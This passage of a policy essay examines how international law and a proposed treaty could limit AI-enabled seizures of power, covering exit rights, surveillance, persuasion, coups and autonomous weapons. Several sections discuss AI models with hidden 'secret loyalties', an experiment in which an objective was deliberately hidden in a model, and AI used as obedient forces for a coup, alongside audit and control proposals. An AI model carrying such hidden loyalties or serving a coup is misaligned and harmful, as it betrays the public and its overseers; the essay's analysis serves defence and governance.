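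Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines people with different ideas of the good life founding communities and competing for members. A community can be as strict as it likes, as long as people join and stay voluntarily. Unlike Kukathas, Nozick allows a central authority to settle conflicts between communities and enforce the right to leave. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the central authority a larger role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), where it stops communities from attacking one another, protects everyone's right to leave and makes sure that children hear about life elsewhere.

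The difference matters most when a community forbids its members to leave. Kukathas's theory offers little help to those members, because he distrusts any outsider strong enough to free them. Nozick and Alexander would have the central body make the community let them go. Members might still lose something by leaving. A commune that shares all its property could reasonably refuse to give departing members a portion, but it could not confiscate their passports or punish their relatives.

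The right to leave a community may still not be enough. Susan Moller Okin argued in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that women in some patriarchal groups have little realistic chance of leaving because they marry early and receive little education. AI could help such women by teaching them a new language or finding them work, but it could also warn the community's leaders that someone was planning to leave. If people lived on an allowance from whoever owned the local AI, leaving could mean losing their income. The right to leave would also be worthless if the same power controlled everywhere they could go.

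Exit rights do not protect young children, who cannot leave on their own. Kukathas concedes that his kind of toleration would leave some children exposed to serious harm. Nozick recognised that children pose a harder problem than adults and wanted them to learn about the alternatives, but this comes too late for a girl who has already undergone female genital mutilation. A regime therefore needs a direct ban on serious and irreversible harm to children. Schooling is harder to judge. The Amish usually end formal education at about fourteen, which helps their way of life survive but narrows their children's options. A regime could reasonably allow this if young adults can still leave and support themselves, though people who give more weight to education will disagree.

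The remaining hard case is a culture that seeks to convert or conquer others. Nozick distinguished people who would force everyone into one way of life from missionaries who hope to persuade everyone. A protective regime can stop the conquerors and tolerate the missionaries. Tolerating missionaries is harder to accept if AI is as persuasive as the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested, because one church or party could deploy a million AI missionaries that never tire. But a ban on conversion would take away people's freedom to change their minds and give every ruler an excuse for censorship. It would be better to require AI missionaries to disclose that they are AI and whom they work for, and to stop anyone from shutting out rival voices.

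Any central body strong enough to stop conquerors and ensure that people can leave any community could also dominate every community. Kukathas's distrust of such bodies looks more reasonable when advanced AI might do the enforcing.

### One document for everyone

In *Value Pluralism and AI*, Crafte proposes a compulsory document on basic values, starting with beliefs, that AI owners should "digest and adopt". The values it lists include competence and rich experiences. Crafte describes his own position as a "secular, Christian, ecological, social, liberal and democratic" pluralism, which suggests how much the document's content would depend on its author.

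If "adopt" means believe, the law would exclude many people. A monk who considers the pursuit of rich experiences a distraction could not honestly adopt the document, and neither could a philosopher who thinks only happiness matters. They would have to profess something they reject or give up owning AI, which might by then mean giving up their livelihood. Value pluralism is a disputed theory, so making it compulsory would suppress some of the diversity the law is supposed to protect.

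Crafte could answer that the list is broad and that almost everybody cares about something on it. But a broad list without a ranking gives no way to choose when knowledge conflicts with survival, so whoever interprets the document would gain a lot of power. Training every AI on the same document might also make the models more alike and worsen the drift. A weaker law could require owners only to read the document. This would do no harm, but it wouldn't help either, since a would-be dictator could read it and carry on as before.

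Having the public write the principles that AI systems must obey would be fairer than leaving them to one author. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes proposals for "Public Constitutional AI", in which bodies such as citizens' assemblies draft these principles. This would give the principles more legitimacy, but it would not remove the objection to a compulsory creed, because a majority can also force its beliefs on a minority.

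A minimum set of protections avoids much of this trouble by regulating conduct. It could forbid people to use AI to kill, enslave or forcibly convert others, to imprison those who want to leave, or to inflict serious and irreversible harm on children. The monk and the philosopher could both obey these rules without agreeing on why they are right. The rules would still require some cultures to give up practices that matter a lot to them. Aztec priests would have had to end human sacrifice, which they considered a sacred duty, and Sparta would have had to free its helots, though neither would have had to profess anyone else's account of what makes life good.

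People would still disagree about which harms belong in the minimum and who may revise it. Rules that nobody can change are a form of value lock-in, but if they are easy to change, the strongest party will remove the ones that restrain it. A treaty could ease this problem by requiring wider agreement to remove a protection than to add one.

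## What international law already covers, and where it stops

States have already agreed to much of this minimum. Treaties forbid genocide, slavery and religious coercion, and a government that uses AI to do these things still breaks the law. But the older treaties mostly restrain states rather than companies, and several do little to protect people from their own government. The newer agreements on AI tend to leave out military and security uses, the uses that matter most for a coup.

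### Force and interference between states

The Charter of the United Nations (1945) forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. States may still defend themselves against an armed attack, and the UN Security Council can authorise force. The ban covers an invasion by autonomous drones as much as one by tanks. Many governments accept that a cyberattack counts as force if its effects resemble those of a bombing, for example if it wrecks a power station, but no treaty specifies which cyberattacks count.

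Customary law also forbids some interference that falls short of force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another over matters that each state is free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. The court found that the United States had broken this rule by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, but not by cutting off aid and trade. By the same reasoning, a government that cuts foreigners off from its companies' AI, as the United States did with Fable 5, is probably not intervening unlawfully, though it might breach a trade agreement. The rule also might not cover a foreign power that floods an election with AI-written arguments to change voters' minds, because lawyers disagree about when deceiving voters amounts to coercing their state.

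A state that suffers a breach can take countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own obligations to the offender. It can also sue if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. After Nicaragua won its case, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, can therefore block any UN sanctions against themselves.

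All these rules protect states from one another. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, unless the Security Council is enforcing the peace. A president who used obedient robots to close parliament but attacked no one abroad would not break the ban on force.

### Self-determination

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and a companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, both treaties from 1966, open with the same article, which gives all peoples the right to freely determine their political status and pursue their own development. States bear the corresponding duty. In its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, the International Court of Justice confirmed that each state owes this duty to all the others, so a government can object to a violation even when the people affected live elsewhere.

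The right to self-determination is clearest for colonies and people under foreign occupation, and much vaguer inside an established state. The Supreme Court of Canada concluded in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998) that a people normally exercises self-determination within its existing state, by taking part in government. A people shut out of government by AI surveillance would have a good argument under this rule but no obvious court to take it to. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, hears complaints from individuals and does not let them claim self-determination on behalf of a people. When the chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in Canada, complained about oil and gas development on its land, the committee decided the case on minority rights and found a violation in 1990.

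The shared article also forbids anyone to deprive a people of its means of subsistence. This could matter if AI destroyed the value of most people's labour, but the passage mainly concerns natural resources, and no court has extended it to wages lost to machines. The economic covenant also gives people rights to social security and an adequate standard of living, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has never ratified it. A state could fully comply with the covenant by paying everyone a decent allowance, and whoever controlled the payments could still dominate the people who received them.

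### Civil and political rights

The ICCPR binds more than 170 states. Its Article 17 protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Article 18 lets them choose their religion or belief without coercion, and Article 19 protects their opinions and their freedom to seek and share information. Article 25 gives citizens the right to vote and stand for office in genuine, regular elections. Article 27 protects the right of members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture, worship and use their language together. Article 12 covers part of the exit right by letting everyone leave any country, including their own. But the covenant does not oblige any other country to let them in, and it has no separate rule about leaving a community.

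These rights differ in strength. A government may never coerce people's beliefs, even in an emergency, but it can restrict public worship and speech for reasons such as public order. In an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, it can also suspend privacy and voting rights as far as the situation strictly requires. A serious AI attack could create such an emergency, and the leader who declared it might benefit from it.

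The word "arbitrary" leaves room for a great deal of surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar privacy right in a separate European treaty. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it held that intercepting communications in bulk is not unlawful in itself, but that the British system lacked adequate safeguards. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it held that police had violated a man's rights by using facial recognition to find him after he staged a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro. Existing law can therefore already be used against AI surveillance of a political opponent. However, the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the court, had expelled Russia the year before, and Russia had stopped carrying out the court's judgments.

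The ICCPR binds only states, but a state can violate it by failing to protect people from a company. For example, a state would be in breach if its parliament let a firm secretly monitor every voter's messages. The covenant may not protect people abroad, however. It covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The United States reads this as excluding anyone outside its territory, but the Human Rights Committee disagrees.

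Victims should get a remedy from their own courts or officials, but this works badly when the person who wronged them controls those courts or officials. The committee can consider their complaints only if their state has accepted a separate protocol, and its findings do not bind states as a court's judgment would. The United States has not accepted the protocol. When it ratified the covenant, it also declared that people could not rely directly on these articles in American courts. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. People in the two leading AI powers therefore cannot take an individual complaint under the ICCPR to any international body.

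One advantage of the covenant over many treaties is that states can't easily leave it. It has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of every other party. A regime that used AI to take power would inherit the covenant's duties and could not lawfully drop them.

### Cultural diversity

UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions in 2005. More than 150 parties have joined, including China and the European Union. The United States voted against it and has not joined.

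The convention mostly permits governments to do things, such as subsidise local films, reserve airtime for local music or support small publishers. A government worried about drift could probably use the same powers to fund a language model trained on Quechua or Wolof texts. Many of the convention's duties only require a party to "endeavour" to do something, but one of the firmer ones requires rich countries to give preferential treatment to artists and cultural goods from developing countries. Parties must still meet their obligations under other treaties, so the convention doesn't excuse a quota that breaks a trade agreement.

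If parties disagree, they negotiate or seek mediation. A conciliation commission can then propose a solution, which the parties must consider in good faith but need not accept. A state can opt out of conciliation when it joins. Individuals cannot bring complaints.

The convention covers things people create. It would protect a song in a minority language, but mostly not a family's habits of prayer or its views on marriage. No one may use the convention to justify violating human rights, but it gives its powers to states, so a minority whose own government closes its newspapers would do better to rely on Article 27 of the ICCPR.

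### Coups

The African Union has some of the world's most developed rules against illegal seizures of power. Its founding treaty rejects "unconstitutional changes of governments" and bars governments that come to power this way from taking part in its activities. Under the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance (2007), such changes include a coup against an elected government, a takeover by mercenaries or rebels, an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election, and constitutional amendments that infringe the principles of democratic change of government. The Charter binds only the states that have ratified it.

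These definitions depend on how power changes hands, so a coup by drones would count as much as a coup by soldiers. They are harder to apply to a president who closes parliament mid-term. The African Union did not suspend Tunisia when President Kais Saied suspended its parliament in 2021. The rules also do little to stop the gradual route that Hadshar described, in which elections continue while AI quietly determines who can win.

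After a coup, the African Union's main remedy is to suspend the country, and its leaders can add sanctions. Under the charter, coup leaders may not stand in the elections held to restore democracy, and an African court may try them. But Egypt, which had not joined the charter, regained its place in the African Union in 2014 after the general who led the 2013 coup won the presidency. The Organization of American States, which includes the United States, can also suspend a member whose elected government is overthrown by force. The UN has no general rule like these, and China is not bound by any regional one.

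### The Framework Convention on AI

On 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-state body separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI.

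Article 5 probably addresses power concentration more directly than anything in the older treaties. Parties must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Other articles require them to assess the risks of AI systems, make sure people can challenge decisions based on AI, and seek to ensure people know when they are dealing with a machine. Each party must consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights or democracy, but it decides for itself which uses those are.

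Phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "as appropriate" leave governments a lot of freedom. According to Hoxtell, the negotiators knowingly chose a vaguer treaty that more states might join. European governments could accept this because the EU was preparing its own stricter legislation, which the treaty would not loosen. Civil society groups warned that the treaty would be a declaration of principles with little binding force.

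Whether to cover companies was one of the most disputed points. European Union officials wanted the convention to cover them by default, while the United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, would only accept binding rules for public bodies and their contractors. The United States largely prevailed, and the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For everyone else, a party must address the risks either by applying the convention's main duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway declared it would apply the duties to private companies, that the EU will do so through its own AI legislation, and that Ukraine chose other measures.

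The two sides reversed roles on national security, which American officials wanted the treaty to cover, partly because a government that abused its citizens in the name of security would then have to change its ways to join. The European Commission had no mandate to include it, because EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of their own legislation. Under the final text, no party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) explains that the exemption applies whether a public agency or a private firm carries out the activities. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

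These exclusions could leave serious dangers outside the convention. A head of state who replaced the army's officers with obedient AI could call it a defence matter. An executive who trained a secret loyalty into a model might be covered by the exclusion for research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. The duties on risk assessment might apply once the model was on sale, but the convention requires testing before release only "where appropriate". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, so it offers little to people who have lost their leverage as workers.

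Enforcement would mainly be domestic. Each party must set up an independent body to oversee compliance and give people a way to complain. Each party must also report to a conference of all the parties. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the convention gives it no power to fine a state or order it to change its laws.

The convention is not yet in force, although some websites say it is. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. Albania became the twenty-first signatory a month later. On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. The United States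 signed in 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act (2024) is in force and is much tougher. It is legislation rather than a treaty, so it applies directly to companies that sell or use AI in the EU's 27 member countries, wherever those companies are based. Its bans, which took effect in February 2025, cover AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and scoring systems that punish people for unrelated social behaviour. The Act also bans software that infers people's political opinions or religion from their biometric data. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for threats such as terrorism and for finding suspects in serious crimes. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7%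 of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The surveillance rules would hinder a European government that wanted to track its opponents, at least if it used the ordinary police. The ban on manipulation is less useful against persuasion. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested gave people more facts and arguments, which is hard to call manipulation when the facts are right. It would also be difficult to prove that shifting someone's political opinion by a few points caused significant harm.

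Hoxtell recounts that member states made sure the Act excludes all "military, defense, and national security purposes". A government that wants to hide a project can therefore avoid the Act's inspections and fines by moving the project to its intelligence service. Its own constitution, the ICCPR and the European human rights treaty would still restrain the government.

### Autonomous weapons

A separate negotiation deals with some of the military uses that these laws leave out. Governments have talked for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian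 law, which governs conduct in war, already requires whoever uses autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that support has grown in the talks for a two-tier scheme, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. States disagree about which weapons belong in each tier, and even about which to discuss. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted to delete it because it might exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy property from the rules. A government could use robots of that kind to break up demonstrations.

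States also disagree about how much human control the law requires. Most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already implies such control, but the United States considered it useful guidance rather than a legal requirement.

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. An October proposal would have had them negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries at the conference supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia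 opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties replaced it with "develop".

Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to two more years of work. Anews reported that government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, since states have agreed to produce a text but it may not oblige them to do anything.

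The experts' last mandate required consensus, which lets a single state hold up the work. Bruun and colleagues point out that willing states could take the subject to the UN General Assembly or negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and they could stay out of a new treaty too.

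Even a strong protocol would do little about coups. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and using robots to arrest a few hundred politicians overnight might not count as one. Some states also want to discuss police use of these weapons, and Bruun and colleagues report that this was partly why many states welcomed UN consultations in New York in 2025. A requirement for human control would stop machines from choosing targets unsupervised, but a general who approved every attack by ten thousand drones would meet it, without needing soldiers who might refuse orders.

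### Promises by leaders and companies

The United States and China have made promises to each other about AI, but not in a treaty. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on what Trump calls "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the talks would take place by November. InfoCom (2026) reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* that the channel had no start date yet, and that it was unclear which incidents would trigger a warning or what information each side would share.

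In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media, quotes him as expecting the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

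The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Without an agreed text, neither side could easily show that the other had broken a promise. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Trump also told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

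The warning channel could still be useful, because if it worked it might keep an accident from turning into a war. The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be to warrant a warning. But the channel would not restrain what either government does to smaller countries or to its own people. Each could use AI to watch its own population while staying on good terms with the other.

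Six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) also signed an accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An honest auditor with full access might well discover a secret loyalty. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and no legal penalty. The accord also places no limits on the government that arranged it.

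### The routes to power and the laws that reach them

None of these agreements limits how much AI-enabled power one person, company or government may hold. They regulate what people do with that power, and often apply only after someone has been hurt, which is too late on Pettit's view.

The agreements also depend on governments to control companies that may be more capable than the governments themselves. Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies, and compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which had its own army. He accepts that some authoritarian governments use AI to strengthen themselves. Many governments have also had no part in making the rules. A UN report he cites found that seven rich countries belonged to all the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more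 than a hundred countries belonged to none.

The table takes the eight routes to power in turn. The Framework Convention appears in it as it would apply once in force.

| Route to power | Existing law that helps | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal workforces | African Union rules on coups; the ICCPR's right to genuine elections; humanitarian law in wartime | No treaty limits the replacement of soldiers or officials with AI, and the Framework Convention excludes defence |
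| Secret loyalties | The Framework Convention's duties on risk assessment and democratic institutions | No treaty specifically bans hidden loyalties; testing is optional in many cases, and most research before release is exempt |
| Exclusive access | The UN Charter, if a state uses the capability to attack another | No treaty stops anyone from holding a decisive capability or makes them share it |
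| Economic dependence | The economic covenant's rights to social security and a decent living standard | An allowance that its payers control could satisfy these rights; the United States has not ratified the covenant |
| Surveillance | The ICCPR and European privacy rights; the AI Act's limits on facial recognition | Courts allow bulk interception with safeguards; the AI Act excludes national security |
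| Persuasion | The ICCPR's protection of opinions and elections; the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | Open persuasion is legal on any scale, and foreign persuasion rarely counts as coercion |
| Loss of public understanding | The ICCPR's freedom to seek information; the Framework Convention's protection of public debate | The duties fall on states, which may themselves control or benefit from the biased filter |
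| Power between states | The UN Charter's ban on force; the customary ban on coercion; the US–China warning channel | Withdrawing access to AI is usually lawful, and the leading AI powers can veto UN sanctions |

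## What a treaty limiting AI-enabled power would have to contain

To fill these gaps, a treaty would have to govern who can command powerful AI as well as what they do with it. No government seems to have proposed one, so any wording is tentative, but two groups have supplied useful material. Forethought's paper on coups ends with remedies for AI developers and governments, written mainly with democracies in mind. The Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights is a draft that draws on a July 2024 summit of more than 50 experts. The organisers' announcement, IEAI's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024), describes the draft as a way to start a debate and gives the goal of taking it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025.

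The Munich draft and Forethought's work barely overlap. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) argue for the Munich draft in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*. They note that governments may use AI to consolidate power, but their examples of uses to ban are things like cybercrime, misinformation, incitement to hatred and sexual deepfakes. Forethought covers coups in detail but says little about religion or minorities.

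### Illegitimate power

Much of the treaty would depend on how it defines seizing power with AI. The definition must not cover a party that uses AI to campaign and wins an election, and both democracies and autocracies must be able to sign the treaty.

Under a procedural test, power is illegitimate if someone gains or keeps it by breaking the constitution. Autocrats have a reason to accept this test, because they face coups too. A general with obedient drones could overthrow China's leaders as well as an American president. Forethought argues that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even the most powerful leaders gain from a rule that stops everyone from seizing it.

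But a ruler who controls the constitution passes this test easily. In 2018 China's legislature lawfully abolished the presidency's two-term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Most uprisings against dictators would also fail the test, since dictators' constitutions rarely permit them.

Under a substantive test, power is illegitimate unless the people subject to it have genuine elections, independent courts and basic freedoms. This test comes closer to what republicans want, but a one-party state could not sign without declaring its own government illegitimate. Democracies would also argue over one another's electoral systems, and a strong state could use a finding of illegitimacy as a pretext for attacking a weak one.

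A treaty could combine the tests by defining illegitimate power procedurally and separately banning a few uses of AI whoever is in charge. The definition might read:

> A person or group takes or keeps power illegitimately if they do so by using AI to disable or coerce a public body that could refuse, review or dismiss them under the constitution as it stood beforehand. The same is true if they do so by hiding from such a body who controls AI that the state depends on.

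| Case | Procedural test | Substantive test | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general takes the capital with loyal drones | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| A company head hides a loyalty in the army's AI | Illegitimate only if domestic law forbids it | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| A legislature freely votes to end term limits | Legitimate | Depends on how voters chose the legislature | Legitimate |
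| A one-party state uses AI to find and jail peaceful critics | Legitimate if its law allows it | Illegitimate | Banned as persecution |
| A crowd that organised with AI overthrows a dictator | Illegitimate | Probably legitimate | Outside the treaty, because people did the coercing |

Emergencies are harder. When Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament in 2021, he cited an emergency article of the constitution, and the constitutional court that should have ruled on it did not yet exist. The treaty could presume that power is illegitimate once AI has helped keep a legislature or top court closed for more than, say, 30 days.

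### Prohibited uses

> No party shall use AI, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to use it, (a) to take or keep power illegitimately, (b) to monitor the political or religious activity of a whole population, or (c) to persecute people for their identity or peaceful beliefs.

Kriebitz and Corrigan would require states to ban any use of AI that inherently conflicts with human rights law or the UN Charter. This goes further than the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), which leaves bans to each government. The Convention's preamble opposes repressive surveillance and censorship, but a preamble creates no duty by itself.

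Governments will object that they must search everyone's messages to find a few terrorists. The treaty could require agencies to log every search, and to get a court's approval of the target before searching for a person's political or religious activity. This would still permit the bulk interception that European judges have accepted, but would make it harder to use against the opposition. A ban on political searches alone would not work well, because agencies can use the same database to find both terrorists and political opponents.

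China would probably reject (b) and (c) anyway, since it jails people for peaceful writing that it calls subversion. Drafters could let states join (a) first and add the others later. The drawback is that the treaty would then protect China's leaders from a coup while its dissidents were still unprotected. It would still be worth having if it stopped one person from using advanced AI to take over a state.

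Persuasion needs a different rule, because a ban on persuasive AI would restrict charities and opposition parties as well as propagandists. Forethought proposes that developers never instruct a model to influence people without their knowledge, and that everyone can read the instructions given to any model they deal with. A treaty could require both. Rich campaigns could still outspend poor ones on openly partisan AI, but the owner of a news filter could no longer lawfully slant it in secret.

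### Armies and administrations

The clause against loyal workforces might say:

> AI in the armed forces and public administration shall serve lawful institutions, not any individual or faction. No single person's order shall be enough to direct autonomous weapons that could be used to seize the state.

Forethought suggests two ways to divide military command. Each junior officer could control a small group of weapons, so a general would still need many human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only if several senior people approved the order, and a court might be able to veto it. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment and, more speculatively, a rule that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. In civilian offices, AI could collect taxes and answer letters but not work for the ruling party's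 campaign.

Armed forces will object that waiting for a committee's approval could lose them a war. The number of approvals could depend on the stakes. A ship could then shoot down a missile at once, but sending ten thousand drones towards the capital would need several signatures. A more awkward problem is that China's army answers to the Communist Party. If the word "institutions" covered a party's governing body, China might be able to sign, and the clause would still stop the party's leader from commanding the army alone.

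Somebody also has to decide what "lawful" means when a president and the courts disagree. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the author enormous power, including through intentions that nobody else could see. If AI deferred completely to a committee or supreme court, its members could stage the coup, while someone might exploit a loophole if AI interpreted the rules for itself. Forethought's best suggestion is to test models against a huge number of strange cases before deployment. The treaty could help by requiring armies to share the results with their legislatures, and by making weapons hold their positions while the institutions disagree. Holding position would still favor a president whose drones already surround parliament.

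### Secret loyalties and suppliers

> Before a party deploys AI in a critical state function, independent auditors shall examine it for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced them.

Access to training data can help auditors find hidden objectives. In an experiment Forethought cites, researchers deliberately hid an objective in a model. Teams with the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Forethought also wants companies to divide model development among different teams and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal any later tampering.

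Companies will fear that auditors might leak trade secrets, and armies will fear that they might be spies. As a fallback, Forethought suggests giving a company's internal auditors full access and outsiders less. This would work poorly if the suspect were the chief executive who employs them. For military systems, a better compromise might be a domestic team whose members answer separately to the legislature, the courts and the executive.

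Audits will miss some loyalties, so a second clause would limit what any one of them could do:

> Each party shall obtain AI for its armed forces, police, courts and elections from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could take over or disable any of these functions.

Three robot makers that use the same company's model would not count as independent, because one hidden loyalty in that model could compromise all three. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance, also argues for a diversity of providers, for the sake of innovation and resilience.

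The main difficulty is that most countries can't find that many independent suppliers. Kenya could hire Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and still depend on the US government. The treaty could therefore count suppliers as independent only if no single foreign government could order all of them to stop. An open-weight model running on the country's own computers could count as one of the suppliers, even if it were less capable.

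### Shared access

> No government or company shall reserve a decisive AI capability for a few of its leaders. Those who develop such a capability shall share access to it, or oversight of its use, with independent bodies that could check them.

Publishing everything would be reckless, so Forethought treats each capability differently. AI that gives strategic advice would be available to the public where possible. Otherwise, opposition parties, auditors and others should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Hacking tools would go first to people who secure critical systems, and several parties would watch how they use them. AI that can do AI research would go to staff and auditors, so that executives couldn't build an AI with a loyalty that nobody else could detect. Few people would have AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies would supervise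 them.

These rules spread power within a country more easily than between countries. Forethought suggests sharing some access with trusted foreign officials and mentions the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada set up a joint committee on nuclear weapons. But those countries were allies, and the United States will not give China its best strategic AI.

A more modest rule could require a state to give foreign users six months' notice before cutting off AI they rely on. The Fable 5 order would have broken this rule. Governments would demand an exception for emergencies, and the treaty could grant one that expired after two weeks unless a court renewed it.

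### Protections for people and communities

> Everyone shall be free to keep, change or reject a belief, to associate peacefully, and to leave a community or country. Minorities and indigenous peoples shall be free to worship, run schools and use their languages. No one shall take these freedoms away by using AI or by using their control over people's income or access to AI.

Much of this repeats the ICCPR, and some diplomats will ask why states should promise it twice. The last sentence is new and would forbid the owner of a town's AI from stopping people's allowances because they joined a union, and religious leaders from using AI to track members who were planning to leave. Kriebitz and Corrigan would add protection for the collective rights of indigenous peoples and a right to opt out of AI systems. An opt-out is only useful if there is an alternative, so a benefits office that used AI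 would have to keep enough human staff to serve people who opted out.

The clause would do less about economic dependence itself. The treaty could also require an independent fund, following published rules, to make the payments people live on. This would satisfy the procedural view of domination. On the democratic view, the recipients would also need a say in the rules.

Like any protection of individuals against their community, these freedoms are not neutral, and a government might complain that they impose liberal values. But a monastery or a commune could still keep its rules for those who chose to stay.

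### Companies and victims

> Each party shall make these duties binding on every company that develops or operates AI in its territory, or has its headquarters there, wherever the company acts.

Kriebitz and Corrigan likewise want states to hold multinationals accountable for harm their AI does anywhere in the world. Forethought adds a rule that AI should never help executives escape supervision by their board or shareholders.

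The United States resisted binding rules for private companies in the Framework Convention and could do so again. But it has previously accepted a treaty that covers companies' conduct abroad. In 1977 it banned its own firms from bribing foreign officials. It then pressed other rich countries to do the same, and they agreed to a convention in 1997. If American AI companies faced strict domestic rules, they might likewise want their foreign rivals to face the same rules.

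The treaty would also have to let victims bring a case:

> Any person or group with reason to believe that a breach has harmed them may complain to an independent tribunal, whose decisions shall bind the party concerned. They need not prove that a secret measure targeted them.

Without the last sentence, a government could defeat most complaints about surveillance by keeping it secret. The European Court of Human Rights already relaxes its usual requirements for this reason. The Framework Convention requires remedies only to the extent that a state's other obligations already do. Mondaq's *Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* reports that the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner criticised an earlier draft for lacking an explicit right to an effective remedy, including human review of automated decisions.

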